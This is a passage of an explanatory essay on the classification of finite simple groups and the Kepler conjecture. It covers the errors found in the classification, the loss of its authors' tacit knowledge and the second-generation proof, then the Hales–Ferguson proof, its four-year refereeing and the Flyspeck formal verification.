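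Even careful rewriting does not remove every mistake. Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon began a second-generation proof in the 1980s to set out the whole argument clearly in one place. *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues, 2022) lists the names of 18 readers who found errors in this proof. Some of the errors are harmless, such as a wrong bibliographic reference.

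Aschbacher thinks the important question is whether people can repair the errors. The mathematician E. B. Davies, who thanks him for advice, sets out this view in *Whither Mathematics?* (2004). Aschbacher considers the proof robust because mathematicians have been able to fill every gap found so far with a moderate amount of extra work and without changing the main lines of the argument. The quasithin repair took seven years and 1,221 pages, which is more than a moderate amount of work. More importantly, though, the repair was local, since Aschbacher and Smith replaced one case and left the others unchanged.

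If 15 errors remain, the risk to the theorem depends on how likely each one is to be fatal, meaning that it conceals a real group missing from the list. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one fatal error is about 1.5 percent. If it is 1 in 100, the chance rises to about 14 percent. Past repairs are some evidence that fatal errors are rare, but they don't show which of these figures is nearer the truth. Even if 1 error in 100 were fatal, group theorists who found 50 errors would have about a 60 percent chance of being able to repair them all.

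Davies makes a similar objection without the numbers, comparing the proof to a chain that fails if any link is weak. Replacing every faulty link found so far does not guarantee that the rest are sound. Even if the proof is more like a web, which can survive many broken threads, Davies argues that a web can still have a hole big enough for a fly.

An error that concealed a group might also be hard to repair locally, because every case relies on the list being complete for smaller groups. If the missing group resembled the known ones, mathematicians could probably add it and recheck the affected cases. But according to Davies, Aschbacher accepts that a group quite unlike the others would reopen the whole problem.

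### Evidence from outside the proof

Mathematicians have relied on the classification since about 1980, and its consequences have not led to a contradiction. How strongly this supports the classification depends on the consequence. One consequence is the theorem that every finite simple group has two elements from which one can build all the rest. Group theorists proved it by checking each type of group on the classification's list. If a group were missing from the list, the theorem might be false for that group, but nobody would notice, because nobody would know that the group existed. There is also no independent result to compare the theorem with, because, as Solomon points out, no one can prove without the classification that any fixed number of elements is enough for every finite simple group.

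A consequence of the classification can test it only if mathematicians can also prove or refute that consequence in some other way. A good candidate comes from the study of groups that rearrange a set of objects. Suppose that a finite group acts on two or more objects and can carry any one of them to any other. Camille Jordan showed in the nineteenth century that some element of the group moves every object. This is because the elements leave one object in place on average, while the identity leaves all of them, so some other element must leave none. For example, the cube's 24 rotations act on its four long diagonals. The identity leaves four in place, the eight turns about a long diagonal leave one each, the six half turns about edge axes leave two each, and the other nine rotations leave none. The total is 4 + 8 + 12 = 24, an average of one per rotation.

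In 1981 Burton Fein, William Kantor and Murray Schacher used the classification to prove that there is always such an element whose order is a power of a prime. In the cube's group, a quarter turn is an example, since its order is 4. Their result is equivalent to a statement in number theory, so number theorists might confirm or refute it without using the list of simple groups. In 2018 a reader commenting on Lipton (2018), *A Dumb Group Theory Question*, observed that nobody had done this in 35 years. For most of that time, the result depended on a case of the classification that nobody had fully proved.

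At least one consequence has passed a test of this kind. Bob Oliver used the classification to prove a theorem about *fusion systems*, which record how the tipping manoeuvre moves a group's subgroups of prime-power order. Andy Chermak generalized the theorem, also using the classification. George Glauberman and Justin Lynd then showed that Chermak's proof could work without the classification. This is only mildly reassuring, because the theorem might well have been true even if the list had a group missing.

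A second proof of the classification itself would be much stronger evidence. The original proof had some duplication, mostly by accident. Three later projects overlap more usefully because they use different methods. For much of their work, Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon identify a group through elements that behave like diagonal matrices. Ulrich Meierfrankenfeld, Bernd Stellmacher and Gernot Stroth lead a project that instead uses elements like the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Aschbacher has led a third, which approaches many of the remaining groups through fusion systems. Solomon wrote in 2018 that completing all three would give two substantially different treatments of most of the proof. The main exception was the odd-order theorem, although Georges Gonthier and colleagues had checked a proof of it by computer in 2012.

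If two independent proofs each had a 1 in 100 chance of overlooking a particular group, both would overlook it only 1 time in 10,000. These projects are less independent than that because the mathematicians involved belong to a small community, rely on the same background theorems and, above all, firmly expect the list to be complete.

### The group that was nearly disproved

John Conway, who discovered three of the sporadic groups, worried about the effect of this expectation. Ronan's *The Classification of the finite simple groups* quotes an article from about 1980 in which Conway wrote that mathematicians had constructed quite a large number of groups after somebody had proved them impossible.

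One of these was the Rudvalis group, a sporadic group with about 146 billion elements. When Conway and David Wales tried to construct it, they soon derived a contradiction, which seemed to show that it could not exist. They condensed the argument onto one side of a sheet of paper and studied it for several days without finding the mistake. But they were so sure the group existed that they put the paper aside and built the group by a method that avoided the contradiction. Another group theorist later told Conway that he too had disproved the group's existence, assuming only that it contained a certain subgroup, which it does.

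The proof of the classification consists largely of arguments like the one on that sheet of paper. An author supposes that an unknown group has a certain structure, derives a contradiction, and closes the case. If the contradiction comes from a mistake, the case still looks closed. Conway and Wales doubted their contradiction because they had good reason to believe the group existed. Conway feared that somebody working on the classification, with no such reason for doubt, had wrongly ruled out another real group in the same way.

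His worry also weakens the argument from repairs. Someone who finds an error in one of the classification's proofs by contradiction will usually expect to find a valid contradiction to replace the faulty one, and may accept a replacement too easily. The kernel of a proof assistant would have rejected Conway and Wales's faulty step whatever they believed about the group, but nobody put the whole classification through such a check until 2026.

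## What knowledge was lost as the authors aged, and what was done to save it?

Libraries will keep the journals that contain the classification, but to use it as a proof, a reader also has to know which paper settles which case, what each author took for granted, which arguments contain mistakes, and how to fill in the steps that specialists found routine. Much of this was *tacit knowledge*, which practitioners share but have not written down. By the 1990s the people who had it were retiring or dying.

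### What the papers leave out

Every mathematician has some experience of tacit knowledge. Oberwolfach's *Explicit Versus Tacit Knowledge in Mathematics* (2012), a report on a workshop for historians, gives the example of a colleague who explains how a proof "works" with an analogy or a drawing that nobody would think of publishing. Group theorists relied on explanations like this for decades and wrote their papers for readers who had heard them.

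The papers also assume that readers already know the literature. Solomon notes that some of the hundreds of articles cite others that never appeared. In 1995 two major papers by Bernd Stellmacher were still unpublished. Remmert and Waldecker believe that Gorenstein had the whole proof in mind, but he died in 1992. His detailed survey of the proof had covered only half of it, and Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon did not publish a guide to the other half until 2011.

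Readers can also easily misjudge what an author was allowed to assume. An argument about the smallest simple group missing from the list may use the list for smaller groups, but it may not use the finished classification or anything that depends on it. Suppose that a group rearranges some objects and can carry any of them to any other, and that every element of a certain prime order p fixes exactly one object, meaning it leaves that object in place. The alternating group on five letters is an example with p = 2, because each of its elements of order 2 fixes exactly one letter. The elements that fix a chosen object then form a *strongly p-embedded* subgroup.

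Bender found all the simple groups with a strongly p-embedded subgroup for p = 2. For odd p, mathematicians wanted to show that certain strongly p-embedded subgroups never occur in a simple group with at least three independent commuting elements of order p. This is true, but Solomon points out that they could prove it in general only after they had the complete list of finite simple groups. In the classification proof itself, they could use only a special case that Aschbacher had proved separately. A newcomer who used the general theorem there would be arguing in a circle, and could easily fail to notice.

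Insiders also had some idea of which manuscripts to treat with caution. Solomon described Mason's typescript on the quasithin groups as only the most extreme of many manuscripts from the late 1970s that the community had never fully absorbed. A reader in 1980 could ask a colleague about the others. People mostly passed on such knowledge in conversation, so it is hard to say how many errors they knew about.

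### Who was left

Remmert and Waldecker's article in EMS Magazine (2026) gives the years many of the contributors died. Brauer died in 1977, before anyone announced that the proof was complete. Suzuki died in 1998, Feit in 2004, Conway and Fischer in 2020, Janko in 2022 and Alperin in 2025. Gorenstein worked on the proof until he died. Lyons remembered three conversations with him the day before, all about mathematics.

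Lyons told this story to Stephen Ornes, whose 2015 Scientific American article, *Researchers Race to Rescue the Enormous Theorem before Its Giant Proof Vanishes*, described the ageing of the field. Solomon was then 66 and had retired two years earlier. Smith was 67, Lyons 70 and Aschbacher 71. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Smith said. Ornes suggested that these four might be the only people alive who understood the proof, which is probably too strong, since others, including Richard Foote and Gernot Stroth, were writing parts of a new version. But Solomon knew of no one, himself included, who had read all of the original.

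Fewer mathematicians seem to have taken up the classification after group theorists declared it complete in 1981. Nobody seems to have counted them, so the evidence comes from people who tried to recruit mathematicians to the work. According to Scientific American, many younger mathematicians considered the proof finished and wanted to do something new. The article's main example of an exception is Inna Capdeboscq of the University of Warwick, then 44, who became interested in group theory in a class Solomon taught.

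Mathematicians kept working in finite group theory after the classification. Solomon wrote in 1995 that it had suddenly made many old problems in other fields accessible, and much new research went into solving them. In 2016, for instance, Gunter Malle and Britta Späth used the list of finite simple groups to prove a conjecture that John McKay had made many years earlier. But people can use the list without knowing how to prove that it is complete, and Solomon complained to Ornes that most people now treated the theorem as a "black box". The article also claims that no mathematician would be comfortable trusting the proof without knowing much about how it works. That is hard to reconcile with Solomon's complaint, since mathematicians evidently were comfortable enough to build on the theorem. Each of them had good reason to work on something new, so very few people learned the proof.

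### Could a proof be "uninvented"?

In her 2012 study of the collaboration, the historian Alma Steingart argues that a proof could be "uninvented" if mathematicians stopped passing on their skills, even if the documents survived. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had made the same argument about nuclear weapons and their designers in 1995.

Steingart observes that group theorists learned techniques from teachers and colleagues in person, and often worked through an argument together before anyone printed it. The published papers were therefore a kind of shorthand for people who already knew the arguments. Once those people were gone, nobody would know where to find the right papers or how to fit them together. On her account, group theorists began a second proof partly because they foresaw this.

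Steingart's account fits what the participants say about themselves, but there is little independent work to compare it with. Remmert and Waldecker write that the history of the classification has "not yet been systematically studied", and cite her article as the exception. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell discuss what the case means for philosophy in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, but they draw on her for the history, so their paper does not independently confirm her account.

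Turner (2013), in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, objects more generally to the idea that a community can have knowledge of its own. He argues that theorists who say this have confused a logical claim with a factual claim about groups. He is criticizing the sociologist Harry Collins, not Steingart. If Turner is right, the tacit knowledge behind the classification was just many individual skills, which different people had to different degrees. It could still disappear, but gradually, and a determined newcomer might recover much of it from print.

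"Uninvention" is also a strong word for what had happened by 2012. Steingart makes a convincing case that the classification was at risk, but she does not show that any finished part of it was beyond recovery. In the quasithin case, the best-known failure, the lemmas missing from Mason's typescript had never been written down, so nobody had forgotten how to read them. Aschbacher and Smith, experts of the original generation, then proved the result again, which supports Steingart's view that the repair depended on people like them. To test whether the knowledge had been lost, mathematicians from outside the community would have to rebuild the proof from the old papers alone, and nobody had tried that.

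### The second-generation proof

In 1981 Gorenstein and Lyons decided that a single series of books should set out the complete proof, starting from a short, explicit list of background results. The American Mathematical Society agreed to publish it, and Gorenstein and Lyons recruited Solomon in the spring of 1982. Lyons told Ornes that they wanted to lay out the logic and spare later generations from reinventing the arguments. They also hoped to shorten the proof from 15,000 pages to 3,000 or 4,000.

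The new proof divides the cases differently. In the original, one small local subgroup that failed the test for characteristic 2 type could move the whole group to the other half of the proof. The new series divides groups into *even type* and *odd type*. The exact definition is technical, but it is close to applying the test only to local subgroups whose order is divisible by the full power of 2 in the order of the group. Kay Magaard and Stroth found that only six simple groups are of even type but fail this simpler test.

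Both types contain small and large groups. Roughly, a group of odd type is small if the only components in its involution centralizers are groups of two-by-two matrices over a number system with an odd number of elements. The small groups of even type are the quasithin ones, and the series cites Aschbacher and Smith's two volumes for these.

The new proof differs most from the original in its treatment of the large groups. The original treated component type and characteristic 2 type separately, but the new one uses a single strategy for both. The strategy is to find a prime p and an element of order p whose centralizer has a suitable component. If p = 2 works, the proof uses involutions; otherwise it uses an odd prime.

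Solomon described the series' five parts in 1995. The volume numbers below come from slides for a talk by Lyons (2019) and from the two volumes published since.

| Part | Subject | Volumes so far | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Outline, general group theory, properties of the known simple groups | 1, 2, 3 | Finished |
| II | Uniqueness theorems | 4 | Finished for the prime 2, not for odd primes |
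| III | The generic case, which includes most simple groups | 5, 7, 8 | Finished |
| IV | Small groups of odd type | 6 | Finished |
| V | The remaining groups of even type | 9, 10 | Unfinished |

The list of background results is explicit but long. It includes the odd-order theorem, the identification of some of the smallest families of Lie type, and the existence, uniqueness and basic properties of all 26 sporadic groups. In 1995 two standard reference works stated many of those properties without proof, although proofs of many existed in journals. The Schur multiplier of M22, which Burgoyne and Fong had got wrong twice, is a background fact of this kind, so rewriting the main argument would not have exposed the error. The authors later added to the list newer results that help to identify groups of Lie type, by a team that included several younger mathematicians.

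Six volumes came out between 1994 and 2005, and Volume 7 followed in 2018. At the time, Solomon expected twelve volumes in all and hoped to finish by 2023, the sixtieth anniversary of the odd-order theorem. By 2019 the published volumes had shown that the smallest group missing from the classification, if there is one, must be of even type.

*The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups, Number 10* (Capdeboscq, Lyons and Solomon, 2023) seems to be the most recent volume as of late 2026. Its 570 pages complete the treatment of the *bicharacteristic* groups, which resemble matrix groups over two kinds of number system, those whose size is a power of 2 and those whose size is a power of 3. The bicharacteristic groups include eleven of the sporadic groups. In 2019 Lyons had planned to use Number 10 for the groups with e(G) = 3, so twelve volumes will probably not be enough. The authors still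 have to publish the uniqueness theorems for odd primes and whatever part of the e(G) = 3 case Number 10 does not cover. Stroth has a 600-page manuscript on one part of the uniqueness problem, and Foote, Gorenstein and Lyons drafted much of another.

### What rewriting can keep

The new series is most useful to readers who need an overview of the proof, as the e(G) = 3 case shows. The outline in Volume 1 assumed that whoever solved the quasithin problem would also deal with some of the groups with e(G) = 3. Aschbacher and Smith understandably kept to the original problem, which was hard enough, so neither team covered the extra groups. Work had been left undone in the same way when Mason stopped, but this time anyone could find the gap by comparing the outline with the published theorem, and Solomon explained it in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*.

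The authors are similarly open about what they may assume. They state in their theorems, as an assumption, that every smaller simple group involved is on the list. Solomon also mentions a result that would help with the e(G) = 3 case, but warns that the authors cannot use it because it follows from a theorem by Ramón Flores and Foote that relies on the classification. A reader of the original papers would often have had to ask an expert about this kind of circularity.

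Knowledge of old errors survives less well, because a new proof replaces a faulty argument without showing where the fault was. This matters to anyone who must return to the original papers, as the authors must for the groups with e(G) = 3. Solomon expects one of Aschbacher's two papers on these groups to extend fairly easily to the new definitions. The other is harder, but Capdeboscq and Chris Parker have written a manuscript that overcomes one of the difficulties.

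Books can also pass on some skill. Foote told Ornes that the new volumes were more coherent and much better organized than the original papers, and that unless the proof was collected in one place, it would become "folklore" that nobody could check. Rewriting can also produce new ideas, as when Bender reworked the odd-order theorem in the late 1960s and introduced concepts that group theorists then used everywhere. But Capdeboscq learned to work on the proof partly through Solomon, who taught her in a class and later asked her to help with missing pieces of Volume 6. Steingart describes this kind of personal teaching, and the project seems to have reached only a handful of people this way.

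Historians are now recording another part of what the participants know. Remmert and Waldecker have spent two years interviewing them and have begun to collect their personal papers. For a master's thesis in the same project, Schievelbusch (*Report on a Talk on the Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, 2025) used letters, publications and interviews to reconstruct who communicated with whom among twenty central figures. Such records may show how an argument reached the people who used it, but no one is likely to learn from them how to carry it out.

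The rewriting therefore depends on the people whose knowledge it was meant to preserve. Lyons and Solomon are authors of all ten volumes, and in 2026 they turn 81 and 78. Capdeboscq joined them for the last two. Even *FormaTheoria* (2026), a paper on using AI to turn this literature into Lean, involved discussions with Lyons and Solomon.

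## How does the proof of the Kepler conjecture work, and why could its referees not finish?

Hales and Ferguson wrote the whole proof and submitted it to one journal in 1998, so its referees could examine the entire argument, which no referee of the classification could do. After about four years, the referees gave up. They were almost sure that the proof was right, but they had no practical way to check the computer calculations that made up much of it.

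### From infinitely many balls to one

A packing contains infinitely many balls, so describing it takes infinitely many numbers. Hales and Ferguson avoided this problem by proving a stronger claim about one ball and its neighbors. They assumed that the balls have radius 1 and that the packing has no room for another ball, since adding balls cannot lower the density. A ball's *Voronoi cell* is the region of space closer to its center than to any other center. In Kepler's packing every cell has volume √32 ≈ 5.657. The ball takes up 4π/3 ≈ 4.189 of that, which gives the density π/√18.

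Some packings have cells with a volume smaller than √32, so the conjecture cannot be proved by showing that every cell is at least that large. For example, twelve balls can touch a central ball at the corners of a regular icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. The central cell is then a regular dodecahedron with a volume of about 5.550, and the ball fills 75.5 percent of it. But regular dodecahedra cannot fill space, so there must be larger cells elsewhere. A proof has to count some of their volume toward the small cell.

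Hales, in *A Computer Verification of the Kepler Conjecture*, sets out what this transfer must achieve. Each center v gets a correction a(v), which may be positive or negative, with two properties:

- the volume of v's cell plus a(v) is at least √32;
- the corrections nearly cancel, so that their sum over all centers within a distance r of any point is at most Cr², for some constant C.

Suppose that n balls meet a spherical container of radius r. Their centers lie within r + 1 of the container's center. No cell reaches further than 2 from its own center, because otherwise another ball would fit. The n cells therefore lie inside a sphere of radius r + 3, and adding up the first property over all of them gives

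√32 n ≤ (4π/3)(r + 3)³ + C(r + 1)².

The balls fill at most n × 4π/3 of the container's volume of 4πr³/3, so the density is at most n/r³. Dividing by √32 r³ gives

n/r³ ≤ (π/√18)(1 + 3/r)³ + C(r + 1)²/(√32 r³),

and the right side approaches π/√18 as r grows.

The remaining task is to find corrections that work. In 1953 the Hungarian mathematician László Fejes Tóth proposed averaging the volumes of up to 13 neighboring cells, and in 1964 he suggested that computers might handle the resulting problem. Hales first tried cutting space into tetrahedra with corners at the centers of balls, but ran into enormous technical complications. In 1994 he began to combine the tetrahedra with Voronoi cells. Jeffrey Lagarias, who edited Hales and Ferguson's *The Kepler Conjecture* (2011), notes that the final rules for dividing space and measuring density take 49 pages to state. In a review of a later book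 by Hales, he adds that it is hard even to check that the rules divide space properly.

Under these rules, the correction at a center depends only on other centers at a distance of at most 4, so the problem has finitely many variables. But there are still nearly 150 of them, and Hales (1998) writes in *An Overview of the Kepler Conjecture* that most researchers thought a general problem of that size was hopeless. Choosing these rules was risky because a single cluster that broke the bound would have wasted years of work and left Kepler's conjecture open.

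### Scoring a cluster

Hales and Ferguson called the region around one ball a *decomposition star* and gave it a score σ, which is higher when the balls are packed more tightly. The score determines the correction:

volume of cell + a(v) = (4π/3 − σ/4) ÷ 0.7209.

The left side is at least √32 exactly when σ is at most about 0.443, so the conjecture follows if no star has a higher score.

In Kepler's packing, lines between the centers of touching balls divide space into regular tetrahedra and octahedra. The balls fill about 78.0 percent of each tetrahedron and 72.09 percent of each octahedron. The score of a compact tetrahedron is the volume of the parts of balls inside it, minus 0.7209 times the tetrahedron's volume. A regular tetrahedron scores about 0.0554, which Hales calls one *point*, and a regular octahedron scores zero. Eight tetrahedra and six octahedra meet at every center, so each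 star in Kepler's packing scores exactly 8 points.

The dodecahedral cell is no longer a problem. Its ball is surrounded by 20 tetrahedra, each with three edges about 5 percent too long. Balls fill only 72.6 percent of such a tetrahedron, so each one scores about 0.09 points and the whole star scores about 1.8. The score is low because it also depends on the space around the neighboring balls.

### From a counterexample to a tame graph

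Now suppose that some star scores more than 8 points. We mark the direction of every center within 2.51 of the central one as a point on a sphere, and join two points by an arc if their centers are also within 2.51 of each other. The arcs divide the sphere into regions. Kepler's packing gives 12 points, eight triangles and six quadrilaterals. The pattern of points, arcs and regions, without the exact distances, is called a *plane graph*.

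The last of the 1998 papers, Hales's *The Kepler Conjecture*, lists conditions that the graph of any counterexample must satisfy, and calls a graph that satisfies them *tame*. In a tame graph, every region has between three and eight sides, and between two and six regions meet at every point. Two further conditions each limit a total taken over the whole graph.

The first budget concerns the score, which must total at least 8. A triangle can contribute at most 1 point, a quadrilateral 0, a pentagon −1.03 and a hexagon −2.06, so a graph with one pentagon needs at least ten triangles. The second budget limits waste, which measures how far a region falls short of the density of a regular tetrahedron. Total waste must stay below 14.8, and each quadrilateral adds at least 2.378. A graph can therefore have six quadrilaterals, which add at least 14.268, but not seven, which would add at least 16.646.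 Kepler's packing, with eight triangles and six quadrilaterals, only just satisfies both conditions.

To prove that every counterexample gives a tame graph, Hales had to bound the scores of regions about which he could assume almost nothing. This was some of the most technical work in the proof, and it already depended on inequalities that a computer had checked.

### The three computations

Hales wrote that by the end of the project, nearly every aspect of the proof relied on computers. Most of the calculations were of three kinds.

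| Computation | What goes in | What comes out | Size in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph search | The definition of a tame graph | A list of all tame graphs | About 5,000 graphs |
| Linear programs | One graph, with bounds on its angles, lengths and scores | An upper limit on the score of any star with that graph | Nearly 100,000 programs, typically with 100–200 variables and 1,000–2,000 constraints |
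| Nonlinear inequalities | Exact formulas for the volumes, angles and scores of small pieces | Proved bounds, for use in the text and the linear programs | A small number of variables in each |

The graph search starts with a single polygon and treats everything outside it as unfinished. It then attaches new regions in every possible way, abandoning a partial graph once it can no longer become tame. The final list of tame graphs must be complete, because a graph skipped through a programming error could belong to a real counterexample, just as a missed case in the classification could hide a real group.

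Three of the graphs needed separate proofs. Two come from Kepler's packing and from the hexagonal close packing, which stacks the same layers in a different sequence. Stars in these packings score exactly 8 points, so approximation could not settle these two cases, and Hales used an exact argument to prove that no star with either graph scores more. The third graph comes from a ball with one neighbor at each pole and two rings of five in between. This arrangement scores so close to 8 points that it became the subject of Ferguson's doctoral thesis.

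Hales used **linear programs** to deal with the rest. The highest possible score for a fixed graph is hard to find because volumes depend on lengths and angles in complicated ways. He replaced the exact relations with linear inequalities that every real arrangement satisfies. Some impossible arrangements satisfy them too, so the computed maximum may be higher than the true one, but never lower. If the computed maximum is below 8 points, no counterexample has that graph.

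For example, the angles around a point must add up to 360 degrees, but five regular tetrahedra around a common edge fill only about 352.6. If five triangles meet at a point, at least one of the tetrahedra must therefore be distorted, and a linear inequality uses that distortion to lower the highest possible score. This general method left fewer than 100 graphs, which Hales eliminated case by case, often by splitting a case into smaller ones with tighter limits.

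The nonlinear inequalities supplied the bounds, and Hales proved them with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, suppose we want to show that x(1 − x) is less than 0.3 for every x between 0 and 1. If x lies between a and b, the product is at most b(1 − a). For the whole range, this upper bound is 1, which is too high. If we cut the range into eight equal pieces, the largest upper bound is 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.3125, still too high. With sixteen pieces it is 0.5 × 0.5625 ≈ 0.281, which proves the inequality.

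A tetrahedron has six edge lengths, so dividing the range of each length into sixteen parts gives 16⁶, or almost 17 million, boxes to check. The computer must also round every upper bound up, because ordinary rounding could make a false inequality appear true. Ferguson spent part of the project's last three months in Ann Arbor verifying many of these inequalities.

The calculations depend on one another. A false inequality could make a linear program rule out a graph that it should have kept, and the program's output would not reveal the mistake. The proof came to 250 pages of notes and three gigabytes of code, data and results, according to experimentalmath.info.

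### Twelve referees and four years

Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, invited Hales to submit the proof. Most journals use one to three referees, but MacPherson appointed twelve. Gábor Fejes Tóth, an expert on packings and László's son, led them.

An earlier, faulty proof gave good reason for caution. In 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley announced a proof of the conjecture. Reviewers at the *Annals* found difficulties in it, so Hsiang sent it to another journal, which received it in November 1992 and, after a fast review, had it in print by the end of 1993. Hales published counterexamples to some of Hsiang's claims, and other experts agreed that the proof had serious gaps.

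University Times reported during the review that the new referees had begun in September 1998. They held seminars that ran for full academic years. They had to decide whether each of Hales's programs did what the proof required. Rerunning the programs would not have been enough, since a program with a mistake can give the same wrong answer every time. The referees could not read all the code, inputs and outputs, so they made consistency checks, reconstructed the reasoning behind each step and studied the logic underlying the programs.

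Lagarias, whom Hales and colleagues quote, wrote that the referees checked many specific assertions in detail and found them "essentially correct in every case". The referees also became strongly convinced that the general approach was right and that it led to computations of a manageable size, but they did not establish that every computation was correct.

Science (2005) reported that the referees gave up after four years and told the editor that they were only "99 percent" certain. Discover's *Top Mathematics Stories of 2003* dates the final verdict to the spring of 2003, which would mean the referees took closer to five years. In a letter to Hales, reprinted in a book from the National Academies, MacPherson called the verdict bad news. He wrote that the referees had been unable to certify the proof and would not be able to in future "because they have run out of energy".

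The 99 percent described how confident the referees were, and nobody seems to have calculated it. Many ordinary papers are probably published after far less scrutiny, without anyone putting a number on the remaining doubt. The referees had not found an irreparable error, and formal checking later found one significant gap, which Hales and his colleagues repaired.

The editors decided to publish, and at first planned to add a note warning that proofs of this kind might be impossible to review in full. When the proof came out, they instead issued a general policy on computer-assisted proofs. Under this policy, quoted in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024), the computer part of such a proof "may not be checked line-by-line", and referees would examine how the authors had guarded against error. The magazine *Plus* described the journal as treating these calculations more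 like scientific experiments. Soon after Hales announced the proof, the mathematician Robert Connelly had similarly suggested that checking it might have to resemble repeating an experiment, according to American Scientist's *The Proof Is in the Packing*.

The abridged proof opened the November 2005 issue of the *Annals of Mathematics*, and the full version appeared in another journal in 2006, almost eight years after submission. *Mathematical Reviews*, which publishes summaries of new papers, still said that "nobody has managed to check all the details". *Machine-Assisted Proofs* (2018), a report on a panel discussion, quotes this remark and describes the published proof as "uncertified".

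### Why refereeing failed

The manuscript was part of the trouble. Hales and Ferguson had written the papers over five years and changed their definitions along the way. Rather than start again, they explained in a later paper how to carry the earlier results over to the new definitions. Notation also varied from paper to paper. MacPherson asked them to revise the manuscript, but they did not want to spend another year on it. In his letter, he wondered whether the referees might have reached a definite answer if the manuscript had been clearer from the beginning.

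A clearer text would have saved the referees time and perhaps frustration, but it would not have made the computations readable. At 3,000 characters to a page, three gigabytes would fill a million pages. Twelve people sharing them equally would need about 48 years, even at the pace Hales would have thought a reader lucky to manage with Almgren's proof. Most of this material was data that nobody would sensibly read line by line. The proof then depends on the programs being correct, and a rounding error or a skipped branch in a program may not show up in the written argument.

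The classification had almost the opposite problem. Specialists could read any of its hundreds of articles, but no referee had to check that together they covered every case. An editor could have fixed this, at least in principle, by appointing someone to keep track of the cases. In Hales's proof, it was clear from the start what each part had to establish and how the parts fitted together. Twelve experts were already reviewing the whole proof, and more could have divided up the text, but they would still have had no good way to certify the programs.

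In January 2003, frustrated that the paper had still not appeared, Hales announced a project to have a computer check every step of the proof, partly to bypass the referees.

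## How did the Flyspeck project produce a proof a machine could check?

Hales called the project Flyspeck, a word found by searching an English dictionary for the letters F, P and K in that order, which stand for the Formal Proof of Kepler. He estimated that the work would take 20 years of one person's labor. The University of Pittsburgh's *The Changing Nature of Proof* gives the example of ten people finishing in two years.

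The project ran for eleven and a half years, from January 2003 to 10 August 2014. Hales later estimated the total effort at 20 person-years, which matched his forecast, though both figures are rough.

Serious work on the text of the proof began only in 2008, when the National Science Foundation started to fund it. A conference in Hanoi the following year turned the project into a large international collaboration. Hales and 21 coauthors submitted the official account to a journal in November 2014, and it was published in 2017. The referees reran the proof scripts, and this time a successful run was good evidence that the logical steps were valid.

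### Rewriting the proof

Hales divides people who formalize proofs into scribes, who copy the original as faithfully as they can, and revisionists, who overhaul it. He was a revisionist, partly by necessity. The 1998 rules for dividing space were so complicated that when he began to spell out every detail, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000.

In 2007 Christian Marchal proposed a simpler way to divide space, which served much the same purpose as the 1998 rules but required more cases and longer calculations. The extra work would have made it a poor choice for human referees, but it suited Flyspeck very well because a computer would check the calculations anyway. Hales rebuilt the proof around it.

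The result was *Dense Sphere Packings*, which Hales published in 2012 as a *blueprint* for the formal proof. A blueprint is a detailed plan that breaks a proof into small statements and records which depends on which. This one turns a problem about volumes into a problem about distances. Take all the centers at a distance between 2 and 2.52 from a given center, and give each a weight that falls steadily from 1 at distance 2 to 0 at distance 2.52:

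weight = (2.52 − distance) ÷ 0.52.

It is enough to prove that the weights never add up to more than 12, along with some inequalities for a computer to check. In Kepler's packing, twelve balls touch the central one and no other center is within 2.52 of its center, so the total is exactly 12.

Someone has to build a library of basic facts about every concept used in a formal proof, so Hales kept the number of concepts small. He also replaced plane graphs with *hypermaps*, which describe a graph by permutations of a finite set of labels, so that nobody had to reason about curves in the plane. He made the chapters as independent as he could and split long proofs into short lemmas so that many people could work at once.

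Hales kept revising the blueprint while others were formalizing it, so lemmas moved and their numbers changed. The team gave each lemma a random seven-letter code that stayed the same in the blueprint and the formal proof. OUIJTWY, for instance, labels the lemma that the two acute angles of a right triangle add up to 90 degrees. The blueprint still left out many details, and the team eventually needed an unpublished 84-page appendix.

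Flyspeck proved the Kepler conjecture, but its proof differs so much from the 1998 one that it doesn't certify the original proof or its computer code.

### Dividing the work

A lemma's statement and the definitions in it specify exactly what a contributor must prove. If the proof assistant accepts the proof, it makes no difference who wrote it or how. Hales took full advantage of this by splitting the text into about 700 lemmas, offering a cash bounty for each, and assigning them to anyone who asked, according to Adams (2016) in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*. Contributors could use any methods, as long as the script added no new axioms and proved the agreed statement under the agreed name. Hales reran each script before adding it to the project. About ten people had work accepted.

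The project had three main groups, led by Tobias Nipkow in Munich, Hoang Le Truong in Hanoi and Hales in Pittsburgh. Mark Adams managed the Hanoi group. The groups' freedom led to inconsistencies. Some of the Hanoi group's proof commands had Vietnamese names, such as *nhanh* ("fast"), and the project ended up with three slightly different libraries for handling lists, which someone had to reconcile.

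The groups also began with different proof assistants. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes a plan to use HOL Light for the text, Rocq (then called Coq) for the nonlinear inequalities, and Isabelle for the graphs and linear programs. Alexey Solovyev later redid the inequalities and linear programs in HOL Light, which left only the graphs in Isabelle.

| Part | Proof assistant | Main contributors | Size | Time to check |
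|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | HOL Light | Hoang Le Truong and other formalizers | About 700 lemmas | About 5 hours |
| Tame graphs | Isabelle | Gertrud Bauer, Tobias Nipkow | 18,762 graphs | A few hours |
| Linear programs | HOL Light | Steven Obua, Alexey Solovyev | 43,078 programs | About 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light | Alexey Solovyev | More than 23,000 inequalities | About 5,000 processor-hours |

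Formalizing the text of the proof took most of the human labor. The scripts contain about 450,000 lines and produce about 1.3 billion steps in the kernel. Excluding steps from HOL Light's own libraries, each line produces roughly 2,500 steps on average.

John Harrison wrote most of those libraries, including the theory of volume and of polyhedra. He also wrote a tool to automate a common step in geometry, which is to assume "without loss of generality" that a point lies at the origin. The tool makes this step rigorous by looking up theorems which show that moving or rotating the figure preserves the relevant properties. HOL Light users still generally have to cite each earlier theorem by name, and Hales recorded about 10,000 of his own searches for theorems he needed.

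### The list of tame graphs

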